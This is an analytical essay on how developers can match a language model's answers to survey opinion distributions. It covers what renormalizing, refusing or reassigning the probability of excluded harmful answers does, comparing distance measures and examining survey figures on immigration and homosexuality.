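# Removing harmful opinions from a target distribution: what renormalization does, and the alternatives

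## Matching a population's opinions when some answers are ruled out

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, and a program draws the reply from those probabilities. A model asked the same question about immigration a thousand times will therefore usually give several different answers, each with its own frequency. A developer can accept the frequencies that training produces or choose a target distribution, which lists the probability with which the model should give each possible answer. Developers usually take these probabilities from an opinion survey, so that a view that 30% of people hold appears in about 30% of replies.

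In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call this aim distributional pluralism. A model achieves it with respect to a group of people if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give a particular response as the group is. *Position* also describes two other ways for a model to handle disagreement. Under Overton pluralism, a reply lays out the whole range of reasonable answers at once, and under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully takes on whichever perspective someone specifies. Distributional pluralism makes most sense where a model stands in for a population, for instance when researchers try out a questionnaire before sending it to real people. Sorensen and colleagues do not want it everywhere; in customer support, for example, a model that varies its answers at random is just a nuisance.

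Populations hold some opinions that a developer does not want a model to voice, and a target distribution copied from a survey includes those opinions in proportion to how many respondents hold them.

### Where the target comes from

Two datasets supply most of the survey shares in this line of work. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, OpinionQA, which draws on 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It holds 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 2017 to 2021, on subjects from guns to automation. For each question, it gives the share of people who picked each answer, both for the United States as a whole and for each of 60 demographic groups. These shares use the survey's own weights to correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents.

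GlobalOpinionQA does the same job across countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Here the share of an answer is simply the number of people in a country who chose it, divided by the number who answered. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The economy gets 41.2% in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia, so a target distribution always belongs to a question and a population together. (The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave the economy 1.35%, which matches nobody.)

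Durmus and colleagues measure which opinions a model represents, but decline to prescribe how it should represent them. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe, warn against optimizing for it indiscriminately, and name racist views as a case where a closer match may be undesirable. Such caution makes sense for questions like those in GlobalOpinionQA, which asks whether "men make better business executives than women do" and whether employers should put nationals ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce. People disagree about which answers to such questions are harmful, but a developer who adopts the survey shares unchanged treats none of them as harmful.

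Researchers are pursuing this aim anyway. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works on pluralism and related topics. They sort the qualifying works into a grid by goal and population, where 18 of the 38 entries fall under distributional pluralism, 16 under steerable pluralism and 4 under Overton pluralism. They caution that these counts describe their sample, not the whole field.

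*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating a country's answers to a question without a survey. A language model picks the demographic traits that seem relevant, and public statistics supply the groups. The model then writes several different perspectives for each group, predicts an answer distribution from each perspective, and averages the predictions. On 28,763 pairs of country and question from GlobalOpinionQA, and on a health-related subset, the error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower, depending on the model and the test set, than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that relies on models trained on the texts of particular communities. The error was still substantial, since even the best of the four models had a distance of about 0.27 from the real shares on the full set, where zero is a perfect match. But a method of this kind could supply a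 target where nobody has run a poll.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can predict a population's opinions. In emulation, the model answers as one respondent at a time, and the distribution emerges from many answers. In estimation, it states the distribution outright. The paper compares models trained only to predict text with versions of the same models trained further as assistants. The text-predictors were better emulators in every comparison, while the assistants were generally better estimators. Harmful opinions are a problem for emulation because a model matching a population in which 12% want to expel a religious minority would voice that opinion in 12% of its conversations, rather than report how many people hold it.

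### The share left over

Sorensen and colleagues point out that distributional pluralism is proportional by nature, so the model will often give common opinions even when they are harmful. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequalities in a society shape its recorded opinions, so copying them naively may reproduce existing biases and exclusions.

As a remedy, Sorensen and colleagues briefly suggest that developers might define "a window of reasonableness", as in Overton pluralism. In Overton pluralism, an answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The window consists of the reasonable answers that also meet any further top-down restrictions, such as safety rules.

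Borrowing the window from Overton pluralism creates a problem for distributions. Overton pluralism uses sets of answers, and removing one answer from a set leaves the others unchanged. The shares in a distribution must add up to 100%, so when an answer is removed, its share has to be reassigned, and the proposal does not specify how.

Suppose a survey asks what a country should do about immigration and offers six answers, from most restrictive to most open. The question and numbers are made up.

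| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| (1) Expel residents of one religion | 12% |
| (2) Admit nobody | 8% |
| (3) Admit fewer | 30% |
| (4) Keep the present level | 28% |
| (5) Admit more | 20% |
| (6) Open the borders | 2% |

The developer rules out answer 1, making it an excluded answer. How to choose the standard for exclusion is a separate problem. The other five are acceptable answers, including answer 2, which many people would find harsh, and answer 6, a fringe view, meaning an acceptable answer that few people give. The excluded mass, h, is the total probability of the excluded answers in the original target. Here h is 12%.

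There are four obvious ways to handle h, the total probability of the excluded answers. Renormalization sets the excluded answers to zero and divides every remaining probability by 1 − h, so that the total is again 100%. Under the refusal rule, the model declines to answer with probability h and the other shares stay unchanged. The neutral-answer rule adds h to an answer such as "neither agree nor disagree". The nearest-view rule moves each excluded answer's probability to the most similar acceptable answer.

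Renormalization is the option people choose without much thought, partly because survey researchers already use it for a milder purpose. When some respondents decline to answer a question, researchers usually drop them and rescale the rest. Grief-Albert and colleagues do this with the human answers to their 59 questions. Santurkar and colleagues leave out the refusal option when they compute a model's opinion shares, and compare refusal rates separately. Dropping refusals is nearly harmless, because they make up only about 1.5% of the human responses in OpinionQA and nobody knows what those respondents think. Dropping the respondents who chose answer 1 is more serious, because there are about eight times as many of them and the survey records what they think.

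### How far apart two distributions are

Under all four rules, the model's target differs from the population's distribution. Quantifying the difference requires a distance measure, and the three common measures can rank the same candidates differently.

In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group of people choose the three answers to a question, and a model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time.

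Total variation, the simplest measure, is half the sum of the gaps between the two shares for each answer, ignoring sign. The gaps here are 0, 10 and 10 points, so the total variation is 10 points, or 0.1. This is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

Total variation ignores how far the probability has to move, and Santurkar and colleagues explain why this matters. Suppose every respondent answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Both models are the same total variation distance from the respondents, even though the first model's answer is closer to theirs.

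Unlike total variation, Wasserstein distance accounts for how far probability has to move between answers, which are numbered in order. Each move contributes the share of probability moved times the number of places it travels, and the distance is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. In the small example, 10% of the probability moves one place, from the third answer to the second, so the distance is 0.1. A model that gives the three answers 80%, 20% and 0% of the time has the same total variation from the group, 0.1, but its Wasserstein distance is 0.2 because the 10% moves two places, from the third answer to the first.

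The choice of distance measure affects results on real data. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared their text-predicting models with a flat guess that gives every option the same probability. The models came closer to human answers in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation. They often missed the exact share for each answer while still putting probability near the right answers.

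Wasserstein distance requires every answer to have a position. Santurkar and colleagues reasonably put a hedging answer such as "neither" at the average of the other positions, but they leave refusals out because a refusal has no place on the scale. Anyone who wants to score a model that refuses 12% of the time must therefore first decide how far a refusal is from each opinion, and there is no natural way to choose those distances.

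Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions using the ratio of each answer's probability in the first to its probability in the second. It is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by the answers' probabilities in the first distribution. The result can be read as the average extra surprise of an observer who expects the second distribution when the answers follow the first. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

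Unlike total variation and Wasserstein distance, KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Put the group of people first, and the third answer ruins the calculation: 10% of people give it, the model never does, and dividing by zero makes the divergence infinite. Wu and Bodhwani flag this for models in general. For a developer who excludes an answer on purpose it happens every time, since the population gives an answer that the altered target lacks. Measured in that direction, all four rules are infinitely far from the survey and the number is useless for choosing between them. With the altered target first, the divergence is finite as long as the target contains no answer that is missing from the survey. (Many papers in this field, *Demographic Pluralism* among them, report a relative, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with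 the average of the two.)

KL divergence can compare the two models in the small example if the model's distribution comes first. Using natural logarithms, its divergence from the group is about 0.122 for the model that answers 70%, 30% and 0%, and about 0.107 for the one that answers 80%, 20% and 0%. The second model is therefore closer to the group by KL divergence, while the first is closer by Wasserstein distance and the two are tied by total variation. KL divergence depends on ratios, and going from 20% to 30% makes an answer 50% more common, while going from 70% to 80% makes it only about 14% more common. A developer may want to keep the proportions between the surviving answers or to keep probability close to where people put it, and no formula can settle which goal is right.

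A model can also be close to a group's overall distribution and still miss one of its answers entirely. Wu and Bodhwani's model is only 0.1 from the group in total variation, yet it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose, so they advise checking for missing answers as well as reporting the overall distance. Ruling out an answer removes it deliberately, but an accidental loss could be easy to miss. If the 2% who would open the borders dropped out of the immigration target by accident, total variation might rise by only 0.02.

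## Deciding which answers to exclude and how much they weigh

In the immigration example, the developer ruled out one answer and could read h from the table. Real surveys are harder to handle, partly because the same answer can be rare in one country and nearly universal in another. The developer also has to choose who decides which answers are harmful, whether to judge fixed answer options or free text, and whether to discard only the harmful answer or all of that person's answers.

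### The same answer at 5% and at 96%

*In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports what adults in 25 countries think of nine behaviours, including drinking alcohol and having an affair. Outside the United States, 28,333 people took part between January and April 2025, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten and through a mixed-mode panel in Australia. Americans answered the question about homosexuality in a separate, mostly online survey in May 2025. Respondents could call each behaviour morally acceptable, morally unacceptable ("morally wrong" in the American version) or not a moral issue.

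Suppose a developer builds a target for each country and excludes the answer that homosexuality is morally unacceptable. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists the shares for all three answers:

| Country | Morally unacceptable (h) | Morally acceptable | Not a moral issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5% | 56% | 38% |
| Sweden | 5% | 67% | 27% |
| United States | 39% | 23% | 37% |
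| India | 59% | 9% | 14% |
| Indonesia | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| Nigeria | 96% | 1% | 3% |

(The rows fall short of 100% where people declined to answer or said that it depends, and rounding adds a point here and there.)

The exclusion is a small correction in Sweden, but in Nigeria it removes nearly all the answers. The remaining answers come from about 4% of 1,037 respondents, or roughly 40 people, so even their relative proportions are very uncertain.

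Differences within a country can be large too. Evans and colleagues found that 40% of Greek men but only 20% of Greek women called homosexuality unacceptable. Among Americans, the figure was 59% for Protestants and 34% for Catholics. Evans and Corichi's *Appendix* (2026) to a companion report on American moral views reports a wider range, from 3% of atheists to 72% of white evangelical Protestants. A developer who builds separate targets for such groups gets a separate h for each, which makes them harder to compare.

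The value of h also depends on whether people who gave no answer are counted. In India, 14% of respondents gave no answer to the question. With everyone counted, h is 59%. Dividing by only the number who answered, as GlobalOpinionQA does, raises h to about 69%, which gives the developer about ten more points of probability to reassign.

The age of the survey also matters, because opinions change. MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong* reports that the share of South Africans with this belief fell from 62% in 2013 to 49% in the new survey. American opinion seems to have moved the other way more recently. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that 34% called "homosexual behavior" morally wrong in December 2017 and 41% did in May 2025. OpinionQA's questions date from 2017 to 2021, so a developer who takes h from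 it may remove the wrong amount.

The same figures include two American surveys taken six weeks apart in 2025, both using the word "homosexuality". The share answering "morally wrong" was 39% both times, while "morally acceptable" rose from 20% to 23% and "not a moral issue" fell from 40% to 37%. Some of that movement is probably sampling noise, since the March survey has a margin of error of 1.9 points. Still, a steady h does not guarantee equally steady shares for the acceptable answers.

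### Who draws the line

People dispute whether this answer belongs on an excluded list. One argument against excluding it is that a moral judgement about sex need not express hostility to a group. The Catechism of the Catholic Church, as Pew Research Center summarizes it, condemns unjust discrimination against gay people and says they "must be accepted with respect, compassion and sensitivity". It also counts homosexual acts among the grave sins against chastity, alongside masturbation, pornography and sex outside marriage. A Catholic who accepts all of this would answer "morally wrong" and would also condemn much heterosexual behaviour on the same grounds.

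The opposing argument is about consequences. MambaOnline, a South African LGBTQ news outlet, says that views like these "undoubtedly underpin the ongoing marginalisation of queer people in daily life". The article offers no evidence for "undoubtedly", and the survey did not measure marginalisation. Still, a widely shared belief that gay relationships are immoral could easily make life harder for gay people, whatever the motives of those who hold it.

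A wording experiment in Pew Research Center's May 2025 survey of Americans bears on the first argument. Pew randomly asked some of the 8,937 respondents about "homosexuality" and the others about "homosexual behavior". If many people separated the person from the act, as the Catechism does, the second wording should have drawn clearly more condemnation. It drew 41%, compared with 39% for the first, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among Hispanic Catholics the gap was 11 points in the expected direction, but fewer than 200 of them saw each wording, so that could also be chance. Most Americans evidently don't make the distinction when they answer, but this may be because they take "homosexuality" to mean the behaviour. If so, the experiment can't show how many of the 39% bear gay people any ill will.

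I don't expect better survey data to end this dispute, because one side is arguing about what respondents mean and the other about what effects their opinion has.

The answer's effect probably matters more to a developer than the respondents' motives, since a gay user who reads it in a model's reply doesn't learn why they gave it. That is a reason to exclude the answer, but a model meant to stand in for Americans would then never give the most common of their three answers.

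A developer who tries to avoid such judgements by letting popularity decide, as the window of reasonableness partly does, will let through any harmful opinion that enough people hold. By the standard of popularity, condemning homosexuality is plainly reasonable in Nigeria and the United States, and arguably not in Sweden. This standard keeps h small, because only unpopular answers can fall outside the window, but it also puts harmless fringe views at risk. Opening the borders, with 2% support, would need some evidence in its favour to stay in.

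So the developer needs a standard based on what an answer says, and such a standard doesn't limit how large h can be. When h is 96%, it is fair to ask whether distributional pluralism is still the aim. If the developer removes the answers that nearly everyone in a country gave to a question, the model can't represent that country on that question, however carefully the developer reassigns the probability.

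If a panel of labellers decides which answers to exclude, the result depends on who is on the panel. Suppose three people decide by majority vote whether to exclude the answer "morally wrong", and that those who hold this opinion vote to keep it while everyone else votes to exclude it. In Evans and Corichi's tables, 59% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats hold it (both figures include people who lean towards the party). Three randomly chosen Democrats would then exclude the answer about 90% of the time, and three randomly chosen Republicans about 37% of the time. Adding labellers widens the gap, because the majority view within each party wins more reliably.

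Real labellers are less predictable than this. Some would let a model voice an opinion they dislike, and others would rather a model didn't voice an opinion they share. But with gaps this large between groups, a developer should at least record who the labellers were and check how much h changes when a different group labels the answers.

### Answer options and free text

When people choose from a fixed list, the developer makes one decision per option and reads h directly from the survey. But each option lumps together everyone who picked it, so "morally unacceptable" covers both a Catholic who follows the Catechism and someone who wants gay people in prison.

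Free text can separate the two, but someone has to sort it. For thousands of answers, that usually means using a classifier, a program that labels each answer as harmful or acceptable. Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, and the mistakes are unevenly distributed.

Suppose 20% of the free-text answers to a question are harmful, 2% express an acceptable fringe view, and the other 78% are uncontroversial. The fringe view is hard for the classifier to distinguish from the harmful answers, perhaps because they share much of their vocabulary. The classifier misses a tenth of the harmful answers and wrongly removes half of the fringe ones. That leaves 81% of the original probability, and renormalization divides each remaining share by 0.81.

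| | Original share | Left by the classifier | After renormalization | With a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20% | 2% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Fringe view | 2% | 1% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Other answers | 78% | 78% | 96.3% | 97.5% |

The harmful answers that the classifier misses grow from 2% to 2.5%. The fringe view falls from 2% to 1.2%, less than half the share it would have with a perfect classifier. The classifier labels 97% of all answers correctly, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal these problems.

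Here the classifier removes 19% of all answers. After renormalization, a view gains weight if the classifier removes a smaller fraction of its answers than that, and loses weight if it removes a larger one. With the other numbers unchanged, the fringe view starts to lose weight once the classifier wrongly removes more than about 18% of it.

The share that a classifier removes is also not quite h. In the example it removes 19% when the true figure is 20%, and the two are this close only because the errors partly cancel. If people check a random sample by hand, they can estimate both error rates and correct for them. This classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly removes 1.25% of acceptable ones (1 point out of 80). The removed share must therefore satisfy

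0.19 = 0.90 × h + 0.0125 × (1 − h),

which gives h = 0.20.

This correction recovers the total but doesn't restore the fringe view's share. The developer needs to measure the removal rate for that view separately to notice that half of it is gone, and a random sample of 500 answers would contain only about ten examples. The obvious fix is to deliberately collect more examples of views near the line between harmful and acceptable. Making the classifier more lenient would also preserve more of the fringe view, but it would usually let more harmful answers through.

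### Removing the answer or the person

The developer could also discard all answers from any respondent who gave a harmful one, rather than only the harmful answers. This may seem natural when a model emulates respondents one at a time, because a simulated person with a hateful opinion looks like someone to leave out.

For a single question, dropping the excluded answers and renormalizing gives the same result as deleting the people who gave them. If 30 of 100 people give an excluded answer, both approaches leave the distribution of the other 70. The approaches differ on every other question, because deleting the 30 people removes their answers to those questions too.

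Suppose question two is about a harmless policy, P. Of the 30 people who gave the excluded answer to question one, 24 support P, as do 28 of the other 70, so total support is 52%. After the developer deletes the 30 people, support falls to 28 out of 70, or 40%. P now appears to have only minority support, even though the developer excluded no answers to question two.

The American figures suggest that shifts of this size are realistic. If a sample has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, deleting everyone who calls homosexuality morally wrong leaves 41 of every 100 Republicans and 80 of every 100 Democrats, or roughly one Republican for every two Democrats. In Evans and Corichi's tables, 71% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats called abortion morally wrong. The deletion would therefore lower the sample's average on abortion from 47.5% to about 40%, assuming that the people who remain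 are typical of their party on that question. They are probably more liberal than that, which would make the real drop larger.

Welfare economists have long faced a similar choice, because they add up people's preferences to judge what is good for a society, and some preferences look unfit to count. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, John Harsanyi distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. If a patient with pneumonia asks for the wrong drug, Harsanyi would count the informed preference for the right one. He also excludes spurious preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste that someone pretends to have because it is fashionable.

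Neither category covers a sincere and well-informed wish to see other people suffer. Philosophers usually credit Harsanyi with the further step of leaving antisocial preferences, such as malice, out of the total. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". Both versions exclude only the preference, so somebody who hates the neighbours still counts when the question is about pensions. For surveys, this supports removing particular answers rather than the respondents who gave them.

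One objection is that it's hard to find a principle that removes malice and nothing else. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore any concern for others' welfare that goes beyond a person's own welfare, whether altruistic or malicious. This is consistent, but it would be useless for an immigration survey, where generous answers are as much about other people's lives as hostile ones. A developer who wants to drop only the hostile answers has to argue directly that they are worse.

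The analogy is also incomplete. Harsanyi replaces a mistaken preference with the one the person would have had if informed, and he admits that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. A survey likewise doesn't record what the 30 people would have said if their first answer had been unavailable. Keeping them in the sample preserves their views on question two, but they don't influence the result for question one unless the developer guesses at a substitute answer.

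A more practical objection is that an excluded opinion can shape a person's other answers. Suppose that question one was about expelling a religious minority and that P is a stricter planning rule for places of worship. Of the 30 people, 80% support P, compared with 40% of the rest, and some of that difference may be the same hostility expressed more politely. Removing only their first answer doesn't remove this influence. Deleting the 30 people would, but it would also discard their views on buses and pensions. If the developer believes that support for P is itself harmful, it is cleaner to judge that answer on its own merits and exclude it from question two.

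## Scaling up the remaining answers

Once the developer has decided what to exclude, renormalization takes one line of arithmetic. Write p(i) for the share of respondents who gave answer i. The new target, q, gives every excluded answer a probability of zero and every acceptable answer the probability

q(i) = p(i) / (1 − h).

In the immigration example, h is 0.12, so the developer divides each remaining share by 0.88, which multiplies it by about 1.14. This multiplier, 1/(1 − h), is the amplification factor, and it is the same for every acceptable answer.

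| Answer | Original share | After renormalization | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Expel residents of one religion | 12% | 0% | −12 |
| (2) Admit nobody | 8% | 9.1% | +1.1 |
| (3) Admit fewer | 30% | 34.1% | +4.1 |
| (4) Keep the present level | 28% | 31.8% | +3.8 |
| (5) Admit more | 20% | 22.7% | +2.7 |
| (6) Open the borders | 2% | 2.3% | +0.3 |

### What fringe views gain

The word "amplification" makes it easy to think that renormalization helps fringe views at the expense of popular ones. It doesn't. For any two acceptable answers i and j,

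q(i) / q(j) = [p(i) / (1 − h)] / [p(j) / (1 − h)] = p(i) / p(j),

because 1 − h cancels. In the survey, 15 people wanted to admit fewer immigrants for every one who would open the borders, and the model will give those two answers in the same ratio. This holds for any h, provided that the developer rescales a single distribution and the model reproduces it. (Ratios can change when a developer combines groups with different values of h, or when training misses the target.)

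What does change is each view's share of all answers. In a thousand replies the model would now propose open borders about 23 times instead of 20. The gain in share is

p(i) / (1 − h) − p(i) = p(i) · h / (1 − h),

which is proportional to p(i), so the popular views gain the most percentage points. "Admit fewer" used to lead "open the borders" by 28 points and now leads by almost 32. Someone who counts in points could just as well complain that renormalization favours the majority.

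The extra share can still matter for a fringe view if a later step uses a fixed cut-off. Suppose a program summarizes public opinion from the target and mentions every view above 5%. After renormalization, an answer passes a cut-off c if its original share was above c × (1 − h). With h at 12%, the original share must be above 4.4%. If h were above 60%, even open borders, at 2%, would appear in the summary, although public support for it had not grown.

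The simplest remedy is to apply the cut-off to the original shares. Another is to use a relative cut-off, such as mentioning every view at least a fifth as common as the leading one. Renormalization doesn't change the ratios between acceptable answers, so it can't push a view over this cut-off unless the excluded answer was the leading one.

A similar choice comes up when a language model writes text one word at a time. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, study methods that delete improbable next words and rescale the others with the same formula as above. After a word like "The", thousands of continuations are plausible but each has a tiny probability, so a fixed cut-off can delete plausible words. They therefore add a cut-off that falls as the probability spreads over more words. A fixed cut-off has the same problem on a survey question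 with forty possible answers, where a sensible view could easily have less than 5% support.

### Why renormalization is the closest target, in one sense

A mathematical argument for renormalization is that, of all the distributions that give the excluded answers no probability, it produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the survey, KL(altered target ‖ survey).

To prove this, let s be any distribution that uses only acceptable answers. For those answers p(i) = (1 − h) · q(i), and substituting this into the definition gives

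KL(s‖p) = Σ s(i) ln[s(i) / p(i)]
= Σ s(i) ln[s(i) / q(i)] − ln(1 − h)
= KL(s‖q) − ln(1 − h).

The last term is the same whatever s is, so the developer can only reduce KL(s‖q). That quantity is never negative. The logarithm of a number x is at most x − 1, hence

−KL(s‖q) = Σ s(i) ln[q(i) / s(i)] ≤ Σ s(i) [q(i) / s(i) − 1] ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the answers that s uses. Equality requires q(i) = s(i) for every answer. So the minimum is −ln(1 − h), and only renormalization reaches it. In the immigration example the minimum is 0.128. If the developer instead added the whole 12% to "keep the present level", the divergence would be 0.143.

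*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives a more general version of this result, for whole texts instead of survey answers. Its method imposes a requirement on a language model, such as that every text be about sports, while staying as close as possible to the original model in KL divergence. The unique solution gives zero probability to texts that break the requirement and rescales the rest. The framework also covers requirements on the output as a whole, for instance that half the texts mention a female character. Rescaling alone is then usually not the closest solution, because the method has to favour some permitted texts over others.

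This matters for surveys because a developer may want to preserve something besides the ratios. If the immigration answers are numbered from 1 to 6 in equal steps, the survey average is 3.42. Renormalization raises it to 3.75 because it removes answers only from the restrictive end. If the developer wants to drop answer 1 but keep the average at 3.42, the formula from Khalifa and colleagues gives about 15.9%, 41.9%, 27.5%, 13.8% and 1.0% for answers 2 to 6. The KL divergence rises to 0.185, the lowest possible for a distribution that meets both requirements. However, "open the borders" loses half its share, and "admit more" falls well below the 20% of people who chose it.

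The minimum-KL result is a good reason to renormalize if the developer wants to remove some answers and has no other requirement, but it is slightly circular, since KL divergence compares ratios and renormalization preserves them. Other measures don't single out renormalization. Its total variation distance from the survey is 0.12, the same as for any rule that adds the 12% to acceptable answers without reducing any of them. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability is moved, is smaller for rules that move the 12% a shorter distance along the scale.

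The proof also doesn't use what the answers mean. Every step would still hold if someone swapped the labels "admit nobody" and "admit more", so the proof can't show what the people who chose answer 1 think about immigration levels.

The renormalized distribution exactly describes the people who gave acceptable answers. Of them, 34.1% want to admit fewer immigrants. The distribution becomes inaccurate when the developer presents it as the opinion of the whole population.

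The precedents from text generation don't solve this problem, because the probability deleted there is an error. Hewitt and colleagues explain that training heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears. Models therefore spread a little probability over words that don't belong, and deleting those words brings the distribution closer to real language.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) describes an even clearer case. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the program that makes the chunks always splits a given string the same way. A trained model nevertheless gives small probabilities to splits that the program can never produce. Setting these probabilities to zero does not reduce predictive accuracy.

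The 12% in the immigration survey are people who answered the question. Hewitt and colleagues count any genuine probability that a method deletes as a loss, so by their standard the entire 12% is a loss.

### When few answers remain

When h is 12%, these distinctions make a difference of a few points. In the Pew figures on homosexuality, h is 39%, the share of Americans who answered "morally wrong". Another 37% answered "not a moral issue", 23% answered "morally acceptable", and 1% gave no answer. If the developer excludes the "morally wrong" answers and the nonresponses, the 37% becomes 62% and the 23% becomes 38%. "Not a moral issue" now looks like the view of a clear majority, although fewer people chose it than chose "morally wrong".

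Renormalization also magnifies changes over time. In the American surveys from Evans and Corichi, the share answering "acceptable" rose by three points between March and May 2025, but in the renormalized target it rose by five, from 33% to 38%.

In Nigeria, where h is 96%, at most 4% of the answers remain, so the amplification factor is at least 25. The published shares of 1% for "acceptable" and 3% for "not a moral issue" become 25% and 75%. A model trained on this target to answer as Nigerians do would answer three times out of four that homosexuality is not a moral issue. The 25% is also very imprecise. The published 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding, and the 3% anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, so rounding alone could put the renormalized share for "acceptable" anywhere from about 13% to 38%.

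The values of h in the next table come from Evans and colleagues and cover several countries. The last two columns are based on a hypothetical simple random sample of 1,000 people in each country, which makes the countries comparable. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure, calculated here for an answer that half of the remaining respondents give.

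| Country | h | Amplification factor | Respondents left of 1,000 | Standard error of a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5% | 1.05 | 950 | 1.6 points |
| United States | 39% | 1.6 | 610 | 2.0 points |
| South Africa | 49% | 2.0 | 510 | 2.2 points |
| Kenya | 80% | 5 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| Indonesia | 93% | 14 | 70 | 6.0 points |
| Nigeria | 96% | 25 | 40 | 7.9 points |

As h increases, the amplification factor rises slowly at first and then very fast. Raising h from 5% to 6% barely changes the factor, while raising it from 95% to 96% takes the factor from 20 to 25. A one-point error in measuring h therefore has little effect on the results for Sweden but a large effect on those for Nigeria.

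The standard error of a share s among n respondents is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a 50% share, it is 1.6 points with all 1,000 people and 7.9 points with 40, five times as much. The standard error grows with the square root of the amplification factor. Each of the 40 people contributes 2.5 points to the target, so missing two or three people by chance could change it noticeably.

Real surveys have larger margins of error than this formula gives, because pollsters weight some respondents more heavily than others to correct the sample. In its Canadian survey, Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed 1,024 people and reports a margin of error of 3.6 points, where the simple formula gives 3.1. The reported design effect, the factor by which the survey's design increases the variance, is 1.36. The same design effect would raise the 7.9-point margin to 9.2. Weighting can increase the margin by much more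 in small groups. Evans and Corichi had answers about homosexuality from 183 Jewish Americans, but after weighting, the margin of error was 12.1 points, the same as for a simple random sample of 66.

A bigger survey would reduce the noise, but when h is 96%, a pollster needs 25,000 interviews to get 1,000 acceptable answers.

Extra interviews don't help with recording mistakes, though. Suppose interviewers accidentally enter 1% of the "unacceptable" answers under one of the other options. With 960 such answers, that makes about ten mistakes. Nobody would notice them among 1,000 respondents, but after the exclusion only about 50 people are left, and those ten are a fifth of them. A survey 25 times as large would have 25 times as many mistakes, and they would still make up a fifth of the remaining answers.

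### What the excluded respondents would have said

Suppose the developer does want the target to stand for everybody, including the people whose answers are gone. Then renormalization contains a guess about those people. Let r(i) be the share of them who would choose answer i if their own answer were unavailable. The whole population would then give answer i with probability p(i) + h · r(i). Setting this equal to p(i)/(1 − h) and solving for r(i) gives

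r(i) = p(i) / (1 − h) = q(i).

Renormalization is right about the whole population only if the people who gave excluded answers would otherwise divide exactly like everyone else. For immigration, hardly anyone asked directly would guess the split this implies, in which 22.7% of the people who want to expel a religious minority would otherwise ask for more immigration, 2.3% would ask for open borders, and only 9.1% would choose to admit nobody.

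The guess has a respectable precedent in choice theory. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom, now called Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. If somebody picks soup twice as often as salad, they should still do so when fish is taken off the menu. Under the axiom, each option has a fixed weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the total weight of the available options. Removing an option reduces the total, so the probabilities of the remaining options all rise by the same factor, which is renormalization.

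The best-known counterexample involves buses. Half of a town's commuters drive, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus, and the buses differ only in colour. Then the company withdraws the red bus. By Luce's axiom the ratio of drivers to blue-bus passengers stays at two to one, so 67% should now drive and 33% should take the blue bus. But people who were happy on a red bus will presumably get on a blue one, which leaves the town at 50% each. The axiom puts a sixth of the commuters into cars for no reason. (The economist Gérard Debreu made the same objection in 1960 with recordings of classical music. The bus version usually goes with the name of Daniel McFadden, who built much of the modern statistics of choice.)

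The axiom fails here because the missing option is a close substitute for one remaining option and not for the other. When opinions lie on a scale, a removed opinion is usually a closer substitute for some of the remaining ones than for others. "Expel residents of one religion" is much closer to "admit nobody" and "admit fewer" than to "open the borders", and some people who chose it might be content with "admit fewer", although it isn't interchangeable with "admit nobody" in the way that a red bus is with a blue one.

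Luce's axiom is more believable when the answers have no order and none resembles the excluded one. If a survey asked which of ten unrelated problems the government should tackle first, proportional rescaling might be as good a guess as any. The axiom also concerns one person's choices, and a population of different people can violate it even if each person obeys it.

The American figures allow a rough check on this guess. If people who condemn homosexuality would otherwise answer like everyone else, one might expect the remaining answers to divide in similar proportions in groups with many such people and groups with few. The last column below, calculated from the tables in Evans and Corichi, gives "morally acceptable" as a share of the answers left after removing "morally wrong" and missing answers.

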